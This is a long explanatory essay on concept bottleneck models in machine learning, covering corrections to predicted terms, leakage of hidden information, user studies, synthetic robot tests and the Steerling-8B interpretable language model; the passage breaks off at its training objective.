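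Koh and colleagues also tested whether the terms protect a model from misleading clues. They pasted each species onto one type of background for training, such as a forest path, and then switched the backgrounds for the test. The standard model misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the model sees that attribute against many backgrounds during training and is less likely to confuse it with the background. The bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, and a different list of terms might not have helped.

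### Correcting a term

Since f depends only on the term values, a person can change one and recompute the answer. This is an *intervention*. Take a simplified knee model with three terms, each rated from 0 to 3, in which f is the formula

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs + 0.1 × sclerosis

(In the actual X-ray models, f was a small network.) For one X-ray, g predicts 1.2 for narrowing, 2.5 for bone spurs and 1.0 for sclerosis. The predicted grade is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.7. A radiologist sees that most of the apparent spurs are image artefacts and changes 2.5 to 1. The predicted grade becomes 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the grade on record is 1, the correction cuts the error from 0.7 to 0.1.

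An investigator can probe a past decision in the same way. Restoring the spurs to 2.5 and setting sclerosis to 0 gives a grade of 1.6, so sclerosis hardly affected the original grade. The investigator can do this without the X-ray if somebody stored f and the three numbers.

We can learn about the model from an intervention without learning anything about the disease. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling could improve the model's prediction of the grade, but reducing a patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis.

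To measure the effect of corrections, the researchers wrote a program that replaced the model's prediction for a term with the annotated value. It started with the terms whose correction had helped most on a separate set of X-rays. Correcting two of the ten terms cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped with birds, but several were needed, partly because the program chose attributes at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

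These gains are probably real but somewhat inflated, because the annotations contained information about the answer. The arthritis study had ratings for spurs and sclerosis only for patients who had at least one clearly arthritic knee at some point, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A zero could therefore mean that a radiologist had already judged both knees to be healthy. For birds, the "true" wing colour was the majority colour for the species, so entering it gave the model a fact derived from the answer. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic.

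The independent model did better than the others when the program corrected all ten terms and slightly worse when it corrected none. Its f had learned from values that people had assigned, so it worked better with such values than with g's imperfect predictions. Independent training is therefore the better choice when designers expect experts to make many corrections.

Joint training can make corrections useless. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, replacing predicted terms with the true ones slightly increased the error. With so little weight on the terms, the number in the "bone spurs" position no longer matched the radiologists' scale, so giving f a correct rating could worsen its prediction. No value of λ is safe for every task, since 0.01 produced accurate terms on birds. A model's accuracy doesn't show whether corrections will work either, so anyone who promises that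 users can correct a model has to test corrections directly. When the researchers replaced the small network in the X-ray models with a simple weighted sum, the models were about as accurate as before but responded less well to corrections, and the researchers could not explain why.

A λ that allows useful corrections may still be too low for trustworthy explanations. Margeloiu and colleagues trained X-ray models with only one term each, using the λ of 1 that Koh and colleagues had chosen. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single term gives an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the term. Jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so the number they produced for the term must have carried other information about the grade, which researchers call leakage. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predictions from the true values. Margeloiu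 and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. However, independent training reduces accuracy on birds.

### Should the explanation be part of the model?

The Harvard group (Doshi-Velez and colleagues) want regulators to treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system, and see an opening for companies that specialise in explaining other companies' models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is the wrong approach for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that designers should build models that people can follow directly.

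Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation of a model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, nobody would need the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. A separate explanation can also predict the model's output correctly while relying on different factors. Criminal record and age are correlated with race in American data, so a rule based on race could predict the output of a risk score that uses only criminal record and age. Rudin suspects that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, of depending on race.

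The Harvard group's test of counterfactual faithfulness partly answers this. If an investigator changes only a defendant's race, a score that ignores race stays the same, but the race-based rule's prediction changes, so the rule fails the test. Matching the model near one case is also easier than matching it everywhere. But an explanation can still fail on a change that nobody tried, and a model that people can follow directly avoids this problem.

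Rudin also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She finds that when the data has meaningful fields, simple models usually do about as well as complicated ones. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in a Florida county as accurately as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. She therefore proposes a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an overview of the field, predicts that under such a rule black boxes would rarely, if ever, be used for those decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

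Images are a harder test of this claim, and Koh and colleagues' results only partly support it. The bottleneck models matched the standard model on X-rays, but on birds the best of them had an error rate 2.4 percentage points higher. Even if bird identification were a high-stakes decision, Rudin's rule would allow the standard model.

The linear probes bear on the dispute more directly because they show how well an ordinary model can be explained in the doctors' terms after training. On X-rays, the probes had an average term error of 0.68 and a correlation of 0.72 with the radiologists' ratings, compared with 0.53 and 0.84 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probes' error was 9%, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Koh and colleagues also probed a model designed to be interpretable but without a list of terms, and its error on X-rays was again 0.68. A designer who wants explanations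 in particular terms should therefore train the model on those terms rather than hope it will learn them without being trained to.

This doesn't refute the Harvard proposal, because a separate explanation system doesn't have to get the terms from the model's activations. It could learn from the same annotated X-rays to recognise bone spurs as well as a bottleneck model does. It could report that the knee had a spur, but not whether the spur affected the grade. Finding that out would require a second X-ray identical except for the spur, which is as hard to produce as the second face in the Harvard group's example of a face-recognition gate. With a bottleneck model, the investigator only has to change one number. I think this ease of testing is a better argument for building the terms in than the probe figures are.

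Even this advantage has shrunk. Koh and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to change a single term inside an ordinary model. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to do it with a small annotated dataset. They train a probe q to read the terms from the model's activations z. When a doctor enters corrected values c′, a program looks for new activations z′ that minimise

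w · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The first part penalises any mismatch between the probe's output and the doctor's values, the second penalises distance from the original activations, and w sets the balance between them. The rest of the model then computes its answer from z′. Laguna and colleagues also retrained models to respond better to such corrections, and on chest X-rays these models responded better than bottleneck models did.

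Their method still needs a list of terms and annotated examples, and Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that very few real datasets include them. Laguna and colleagues got usable labels from a model that matches images with text, which could reduce the work of annotating. The retraining also has to happen before the model makes any decision that somebody may later want to probe. In practice, both approaches require much the same preparation.

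A model can show terms next to an answer without using them to reach it. Koh and colleagues trained another model to predict the terms and the species side by side, and it was their most accurate on birds, with an error rate of 16.2%. It can list a black wing and a hooked beak beside the name of a species, but changing either term doesn't change the name. A buyer could easily mistake it for a bottleneck model, and would have to try an intervention to tell the difference.

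A real bottleneck model is also only partly open to inspection. People can inspect the step from terms to answer, but g, which detects the terms, is an ordinary image model, and nobody can easily say why it detected a spur. Margeloiu and colleagues used software that highlights the pixels behind a prediction, and for "wing pattern" it highlighted the whole bird. They caution that the highlighting methods may be at fault.

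### What people did with the terms

The program that made the corrections in 2020 never entered a wrong value or ignored a mistake. Koh and colleagues suggested that a radiologist working with a bottleneck model might outperform either one alone, but said showing this would require studies with people.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such studies, both run online. In the final samples, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The model used six terms for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. One group worked without help, a second saw the model's answer, a third saw the answer and the terms, and a fourth could also switch terms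 on or off and see whether the answer changed.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 76% | 73% |
| Accuracy with the model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Accuracy with answer and terms | 83% | 82% |
| Accuracy with answer and changeable terms | 83% | 83% |
| Wrong terms that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correct terms that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| People who never changed a term | 36% | 35% |
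| Accuracy on items where people changed a term | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed none | 83% | 79% |

Seeing the terms helped people little more than seeing only the model's answer. With emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw terms did significantly better than people without help, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only the answer.

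Bogani and colleagues find a clearer benefit among people who used the controls. Without the 30 participants who never changed a term, accuracy in the fourth sparrow group rises to 86%, significantly above the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. This evidence is thin because the result only just passes the usual threshold for significance, and it comes from removing a third of one group and nobody from the other. People who changed terms may also be more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no comparable difference with emails, so carefulness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

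One result was more encouraging. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw the terms but couldn't change them judged it correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer. This matters because explanations are largely meant to help people catch the model's mistakes. However, neither the group that could change the terms nor the sparrow groups showed a significant gain of this kind.

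Bogani and colleagues conclude that terms are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily see whether a term applies, and interact with the model. Their supplementary data suggest that, for terms to help, the model's mistakes must also come from wrong term values. On 1,000 test emails, the model was 92.3% accurate with its own term values and about 93% accurate with the annotated ones, so correcting every value would barely have improved its overall accuracy. On sparrows, the annotated values raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. This contrast may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

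The email model also shows that a model can classify accurately and still explain its answers badly. It classified over nine emails in ten correctly, but detected only 7% of the requests to open an attachment and 24% of the requests to reply. Anyone who relied on its terms to describe an email would often have been misled. The explanations were also incomplete, because the screen showed each term only as present or absent, while the model also used how strongly it detected each one. Two emails with identical terms on screen could therefore get different answers.

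The terms shown to users have to match the labels the annotators used, and one of the sparrow terms did not. The researchers trained a detector on birds labelled "brown crown", which describes colour, but presented it to participants as "crested head", which they defined as a tuft of raised feathers. A participant who saw no tuft and switched the term off may have been correcting something the detector had not been trained to detect.

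Even when the model was right about a sparrow, people who could see its terms but not change them seemed less likely to accept its answer the more terms it got wrong. People who could change the terms showed no such tendency. The effect was small, and Bogani and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

The participants didn't have to be experts. The researchers recruited British adults online and paid them £1.30 each, with a £5 bonus for the most accurate. An earlier study by Jack Furby and colleagues recruited people with expertise in dermatology, but Bogani and colleagues point out that it had no group working without help, so it can't show how much the model contributed.

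## A test with synthetic robots: missing terms and hidden information

The ten arthritis terms nearly determine the grade, but in most tasks nobody knows whether the list of terms contains everything that matters. When a bottleneck model does badly, researchers can't tell whether the problem is the model or the list. Of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed, 72 use the bird photographs, but these don't help much because their labels contain errors and gaps. The team therefore built a task from scratch, so that they knew the rule linking terms to outcomes.

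### A rule that the researchers wrote

The task is to sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 points for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows, and then a further 16.5. The chance that it is a Glorp is

P(Glorp) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4.2 × score))

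A robot with a closed mouth, a round body, pointy feet and none of the other features scores 6 + 6 + 8 − 16.5 = 3.5, so it is almost certainly a Glorp. With knees, it scores 0.5, and the chance that it is a Glorp drops to 89%. With knees and elbows, it scores −1.5 and is almost certainly a Drent. Knees and elbows therefore make little difference for most robots but decide the close cases. Anyone who knew every feature would be right 99% of the time.

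The models used pictures 32 pixels wide, in which their detectors could identify knees no better than by guessing. Feet come in ten shapes, five pointy and five flat. The training pictures included only six of these shapes, while the test pictures included all ten equally often.

Skirzyński and colleagues compared five lists of terms:

- The *true list* has seven of the eight features in the rule. It leaves out only elbows.
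- The *sampled list* has the 12 terms that an annotator might write down after looking at the training pictures. It has a separate term for each of the six foot shapes, because the annotator doesn't know that only pointiness matters.
- The *machine-labelled list* has the same 12 terms, but the labels come from CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image.
- The *machine-written list* has 12 terms that a language model chose.
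- The *word list* has 12 single words, which the researchers picked using CLIP's rankings.

Corrections came from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert, and a language model. The simulated expert was a program that gave the right value for each term 80% of the time. The language model was given a larger version of the picture and was also right about 80% of the time. The researchers corrected a robot's terms only if doing so seemed reasonably likely to change the model's answer.

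| Term list | No corrections | True values | Simulated expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Sampled | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| Machine-labelled | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| Machine-written | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

The last three columns give the accuracy after correcting every term of the chosen robots.

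### What an incomplete list costs

An ordinary network that predicted a robot's type directly from its picture was right 88% of the time. With the true list, the bottleneck model was less accurate than that before any corrections, largely because it couldn't detect knees. Correcting one term per robot raised its accuracy to 91.8%, nearly as high as when all of them were corrected.

With the sampled list, the model remained less accurate than the ordinary network even after every correction. A robot with an unfamiliar foot gets a "no" for each of the six foot terms. All six answers are right, so there is nothing to correct, but they don't include whether the foot is pointy. The model's accuracy was 77% on these robots and 92% on the others. With the true list, it was 91% and 93%.

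Some newer designs pass extra information from the picture to the final step, which might make up for a missing term. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three, and with the sampled list none of them outperformed the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. One was the concept embedding model, which represents each term by a list of numbers instead of a single one. A linear probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet used those numbers to classify feet as pointy or not with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on the familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The numbers therefore contained the information, but in a form that the final step had never been trained to use.

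A designer's constraint can also make the model ignore a term. Knees occur in both types of robot, so a designer might reasonably forbid the model to count them against a robot being a Glorp. When the researchers imposed this constraint, the model stopped using knees. Its accuracy before corrections rose because it no longer relied on guesses about knees, so a designer who checked only that figure would have approved the change. But correcting every term then added only 1 to 2 points, instead of about 8.

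Bottleneck models do much better when the list of terms is complete by definition. In a second task, Skirzyński and colleagues had models check Sudoku boards, which are valid if each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The models passed uncertain boards to a person, with a target of 99% accuracy on the rest. The standard bottleneck model handled 80% of the boards without help, compared with 3% for the ordinary network. But every term is another chance to make a mistake. When the researchers made the digits harder to read, accuracy on each term fell from 97.5% to 92.3%, and the share of boards with at least one wrong term rose from 25% to 59%.

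### Terms and corrections from machines

Annotating images by hand is expensive, so designers often ask another model to choose the terms, label the images or make the corrections. Designers can use the synthetic robots to check how well this works. On all three machine-made lists, entering the true values made the standard bottleneck model less accurate. With the machine-labelled list, its accuracy dropped to 53.6%, little better than chance.

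The researchers found the same problem in real images. With clinicians' labels for photographs of skin lesions, correcting every term raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. With CLIP's labels, correcting a few terms lowered accuracy from 69.7% to about 60%, and correcting all of them brought it back to only 68.8%. On 25 species of birds, correcting every term lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 44.5% for the model with CLIP's labels, but raised it from 39.6% to 70.6% for the model with human labels.

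On the true and sampled lists, the language model's corrections achieved only 11% of the gain that perfect corrections would have brought, while the simulated expert's achieved 42%, although both were right about equally often. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the terms, but the language model was right about knees only half the time, and knees were the term that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers for knees, the results swapped too. With the true list and one correction per robot, the language model's result rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how useful their corrections will be, because their usefulness depends on the reviewer's accuracy on the terms that the model being corrected gets wrong.

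Even when the expert made the corrections, accuracy with the true list was higher after one correction per robot (88.6%) than after the expert corrected everything (86.0%). This is presumably because the expert replaced many values that the model had already got right.

### How a term can carry hidden information

True values can make a model worse because of leakage, the extra information about the outcome that a term's number can carry.

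Suppose a robot's type depends only on its feet, but the list contains only "knees". There are equal numbers of four kinds of robot. The detector gives each robot a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 means the robot has knees.

| Robot | Number for "knees" | True type | Answer from the number | Answer after someone enters the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knees, pointy feet | 0.9 | Glorp | Glorp | Glorp |
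| Knees, flat feet | 0.7 | Drent | Drent | Glorp |
| No knees, pointy feet | 0.3 | Glorp | Glorp | Drent |
| No knees, flat feet | 0.1 | Drent | Drent | Drent |

The detector is right about knees every time. But its outputs are 0.2 higher for robots with pointy feet, so the final step can learn that 0.9 and 0.3 mean Glorp while 0.7 and 0.1 mean Drent. The model then classifies every robot correctly, using a term that has nothing to do with the answer. When a person confirms that a flat-footed robot has knees by entering 1, the final step treats this like 0.9, the closest of those four numbers, and changes the answer to Glorp. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the entries are correct.

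Joint training encourages this, as Margeloiu and colleagues found with the knee X-rays. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found it in sequential training too, where training does not reward the detector for including the extra information. For example, a detector may be more confident about knees when the feet are pointy, and the final step can learn to use that difference in confidence.

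To test for leakage, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. They replaced the detector's number with "yes" if it was above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. This changes no answer about any term, so a drop in accuracy must come from losing the exact number. In the example above, accuracy would drop from 100% to 50%. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose terms the researchers replaced.

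| Term list | Model's own yes-or-no answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Sampled | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| Machine-labelled | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Machine-written | −7.8 | −7.8 |
| Words | −5.2 | −5.2 |

On the machine-written and word lists, replacing the model's numbers with its own yes-or-no answers reduced its performance exactly as much as replacing them with the true answers. The harm therefore came from replacing the numbers, not from the content of the corrections. With the true and sampled lists, the final step had learned from true yes-or-no values, and performance did not drop.

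The test can overstate leakage. A value of 0.6 may just reflect the detector's uncertainty about the knees, which the final step can legitimately use. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives an example where a model can detect one class only by using this uncertainty. In the models with machine-made lists, the researchers also replaced each score with an unusually high or low one, and the final step may have handled such extremes badly. The size of the drop is therefore better treated as an upper limit on leakage.

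### Measures and remedies

Researchers also measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for the true value of a term, Ĉ for the model's number, and Y for the outcome. A term leaks information about the outcome if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, knowing whether a robot has knees gives 0 bits of information about its type, and knowing the detector's number gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1 bit.

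Skirzyński and colleagues calculated a score of this kind for models trained on the sampled list. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.05 and the concept embedding model 0.10. The standard model had lost nothing when they entered its own answers, so its numbers probably contained extra information that its final step didn't use. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the type from the picture and largely bypassed the terms, so a low score doesn't prove that a model relies on its terms.

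The obvious remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the final step, but this usually lowers accuracy. In a comparison on birds in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), jointly trained models were 65.0% accurate with yes-or-no values and 70.8% with graded ones, while an ordinary network reached 91.9%. Mahinpei and colleagues also warn that leakage may persist whatever form the values take, and a pattern of yes-or-no answers across many terms can still encode extra information.

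Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) write in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training the final step on the detector's probabilities improves its answers but corrupts the term predictions and makes corrections less useful. They propose two designs, one with an extra channel of unnamed values beside the terms and one that predicts the terms one after another. According to Galliamov and colleagues, the extra channel weakens corrections, and predicting the terms in sequence makes them harder to separate.

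Galliamov and colleagues instead add a penalty during training for every bit of information that the term values carry about the image, so that the values keep only the necessary information. The penalty requires no new labels, and they report less leakage and more reliable corrections. The gains in accuracy vary. On a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the penalty raised one model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the ordinary network's 86.6%. On birds, the jointly trained model with graded values improved less, from 70.8% to 72.7%, and on another set of animal photographs the penalty made some models slightly worse.

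*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) lets people see what a term means in its model. The model divides an image into parts and matches each part to one of a set of example pictures labelled with terms. If only two of the pictures are labelled "red", the model applies "red" to the parts it matches to either one. A person who finds a wrong picture can relabel or delete it. The model is about as accurate as other bottleneck models, but it needs another model to divide the images, and it can't supply a term that nobody listed.

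### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers shouldn't try to eliminate leakage. Lists of terms are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only its listed terms will usually be inaccurate, and few people will want it. A better aim is *benign leakage*, which must meet two conditions. First, the extra values must contain any information about the outcome that is in the image but not in the terms. Second, the information that belongs to a term must stay in the part of the model that changes when somebody corrects that term.

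To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a second error to the training objective. Write r for the unnamed values. During training, the program also replaces all the predicted terms with their true values c and measures

L_Y(f(c, r), y)

The final step must then give good answers from true terms and can't rely on hidden information in the numbers that a correction would overwrite. This added only about 10% to the training time for one type of model.

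In the main experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 22 of the 112 bird terms. An independently trained bottleneck model identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same terms, 500 unnamed values and the extra training identified 73.3%, detected the terms almost equally well, and improved when people corrected the terms. The two models relied on similar terms. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights, about as many as two independently trained models shared.

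This is good evidence that corrections can still work despite leakage, but weaker evidence that the model is as interpretable as one without leakage. Five hundred small weights can have a large combined effect, and the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than the 22 terms. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of terms, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is better. But explaining why a model gave an answer is different from explaining why the answer is right. An incomplete list can't explain why a bird is a crow, but it can fully explain why a model without leakage answered "crow", since that model used nothing else. A hospital may care more about getting the right answer, but somebody contesting a decision needs to know how the system made it.

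The claim about corrections also needs qualification, because the two conditions don't guarantee that a correction helps. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that a correction can increase the average error by any amount, even if a model meets the second condition exactly and comes as close as you like to meeting the first.

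However, the unnamed values may compensate for the detector's mistakes. Suppose a knee model adds its rating for bone spurs to an unnamed value, and the correct total is 2. On blurred X-rays, the detector rates the spurs 1 instead of 2, and the model has learned to add the missing 1 through the unnamed value. If a radiologist then corrects the rating to 2, the total rises to 3 and is no longer correct.

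Verghese and colleagues also point out that the extra training checks only what happens when somebody corrects every term, whereas a busy expert might correct two or three out of hundreds. They trained models on 80 lists of 50 bird terms and corrected the terms in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training, correcting every term slightly reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

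They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever one more correction makes the answer worse:

max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

This cut the average size of the worst harm by 93% with almost no change in accuracy, but it reduced the share of orders with a harmful point only to 51.4%. The problem was worse for less complete lists. However, the harms had been small to begin with, and an expert wouldn't correct terms at random.

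*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix the compensation problem. Its model learns how the unnamed values vary with the terms, so when somebody corrects a term, the model adjusts the related unnamed values too. In the knee example, correcting the spurs term could remove the extra 1. The model was more accurate than competing designs when the list of terms was incomplete, and corrections still worked. But people still can't tell what the unnamed values stand for.

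### Storing term values

Leakage affects what a decision record has to contain. Suppose the system in the "knees" example logs only yes-or-no answers. Two robots with knees then have identical records, but the system called one a Glorp and the other a Drent. Nobody could use the log to answer the Harvard group's question about why similar cases were decided differently, or even to reproduce the decisions. The log has to store the exact numbers (0.9 and 0.7) and any unnamed values.

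An engineer can use those numbers to replay both decisions exactly, but still can't explain them in terms of knees. Probing can also mislead. Changing the second robot's 0.7 to 0 leaves the answer as Drent, which suggests that knees made no difference. But changing it to 1 makes the answer Glorp, even though 0.7 and 1 both mean that the robot has knees.

In lending, the hidden information could be a proxy for race. A model's number for "insufficient income" might be slightly higher for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, which could turn a few approvals into refusals. The refusal letter would give income as the reason, and a log of yes-or-no answers would appear to confirm that.

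The problem also arises beyond images. Skirzyński and colleagues note that some software now asks a language model fixed questions and uses a rule to turn the answers into a decision, which effectively makes it a bottleneck model. The language model returns a probability with each answer. If the rule uses those probabilities, a log of only the answers is incomplete.

Exact records make leakage easier to find. An auditor can take a year of decisions, replace each term's number with the model's yes-or-no answer, rerun the final step, and count how many outcomes change. In the "knees" example, half of the outcomes would change.

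## Steerling-8B: a language model trained on 33,000 listed terms

The bottleneck models for knees, birds and robots used lists of at most 112 terms. A language model writes about everything from state elections to gradient descent, so nobody could write its list by hand. In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion adjustable numbers that learned 33,732 listed terms while it learned to write. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

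A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it scores every token in its vocabulary and is more likely to write tokens with higher scores. Explaining what the model wrote therefore means explaining these scores.

Earlier bottleneck language models were smaller and used far fewer terms. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Chung-En Sun and colleagues had ChatGPT define terms for particular tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Backpack language models give each token several unnamed "sense" vectors. PRISM, a 2026 design, builds each prediction from a mixture of learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. This links its predictions to training data, but PRISM has no list of terms either.

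### How Atlas produced the list

Guide Labs made its list with an automated pipeline called Atlas. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks, most about 150 tokens long, or 256 for mathematics and code. An existing language model, Mistral Small, then gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for its topic, purpose and tone. A passage about a video game, for example, got "gaming", "informational guide", "neutral" and "streaks". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

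Software then grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, which should put "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" together. Mistral scored each cluster for coherence, and the team discarded about 17,000. Mistral named each remaining cluster and described it in one sentence, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. Almost all the labels on the final list are content terms like "missing dog". The rest are about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to AI alignment.

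The team trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign terms to chunks of the training text, and ran it on 11 billion chunks containing 1.5 trillion tokens. These labels are noisy. When Mistral rated how well terms fitted their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, the annotator's choices for new chunks averaged 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". The team counted a 2 as a success, although it means the term is only tangentially related to the text. Mistral was also used to help write the list of terms, which may have biased its ratings, but people who rated small samples gave scores about 0.4 points higher.

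The list reflects the training text, so 38% of the terms belong to science and only 8% to medicine. Most are topics, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, and this limits what the terms can explain. If a language model writes a letter refusing a loan, a topic such as "personal income" may well rank high among the terms behind it. But the same topic would probably rank high for an approval letter, because both letters are about income. The applicant needs a term that gives the reason, such as "insufficient income".

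### Did people recognise the terms?

A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each term *c*, they listed the words *w* with the highest lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

Lift is how much more common a word is in chunks labelled with a term than in text generally. If "ballot" is 200 times as common in chunks labelled "state elections" as in text generally, its lift for that term is 200.

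In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for 100 terms, wrote their own names for the terms, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable idea. They judged the words recognisable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27%, and incoherent in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the words for 34 of the terms, without knowing the source of each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from similar terms averaged 2.72 or less.

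Atlas is therefore good at naming a set of words, at least on a sample of one term in a thousand. The first phase suggests, however, that a substantial minority of the terms have no clear meaning to name. Neither phase involved Steerling, so the study can't show whether the model uses a term in the sense its name suggests.

### Splitting a score into parts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It fills in a block of 64 blanks, beginning with the one it predicts with the most confidence, rather than writing strictly from left to right. During training, a program hides tokens at random and the model learns to restore them.

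At each position, a network of 32 layers produces a *hidden state* h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model computes the score of token y directly as h·W_y. Here W_y is another list of 4,096 numbers, which belongs to that token, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Steerling first rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

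- k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ is the known part. kᵢ is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly the model detects listed term i, and Kᵢ is the term's direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learns in training.
- û = Σ uⱼUⱼ is the same thing for 101,196 unlabelled terms, which the model develops by itself.
- ε = h − k̂ − û is the residual, meaning whatever the terms leave over.

In the finished model, at most 32 listed and 128 unlabelled terms count at any position. The score is then a simple sum:

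ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Listed term i contributes kᵢ × (Kᵢ·W_y) to the logit for token y, according to *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the model.

Suppose the model is completing "The doctor prescribed a course of ...", and the candidate next tokens are "antibiotics" and "lessons". "Fit" is Kᵢ·W_y, or how strongly a term's direction favours a token.

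| Part | Strength | Fit with "antibiotics" | Contribution | Fit with "lessons" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial infection | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Clinical tone | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Teaching | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| An unlabelled term | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 | | 1.1 |
| Total score | | | 6.0 | | 2.0 |

A lead of 4 points makes "antibiotics" about 55 times as likely as "lessons" (e⁴ ≈ 55). The unlabelled term is the second-largest contributor to "antibiotics", but it adds the same 1.2 to "lessons", so it has no effect on the choice between them. Explaining why the model wrote one word rather than another therefore requires comparing the contributions to both.

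An investigator can also use the table to see the effect of changing one term. Setting "bacterial infection" to 0 and leaving everything else alone lowers "antibiotics" to 2.4, raises "lessons" to 2.9, and changes the model's choice.

### What each part of the training does

The training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

L = L_LM + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_rec + λ₃L_indep

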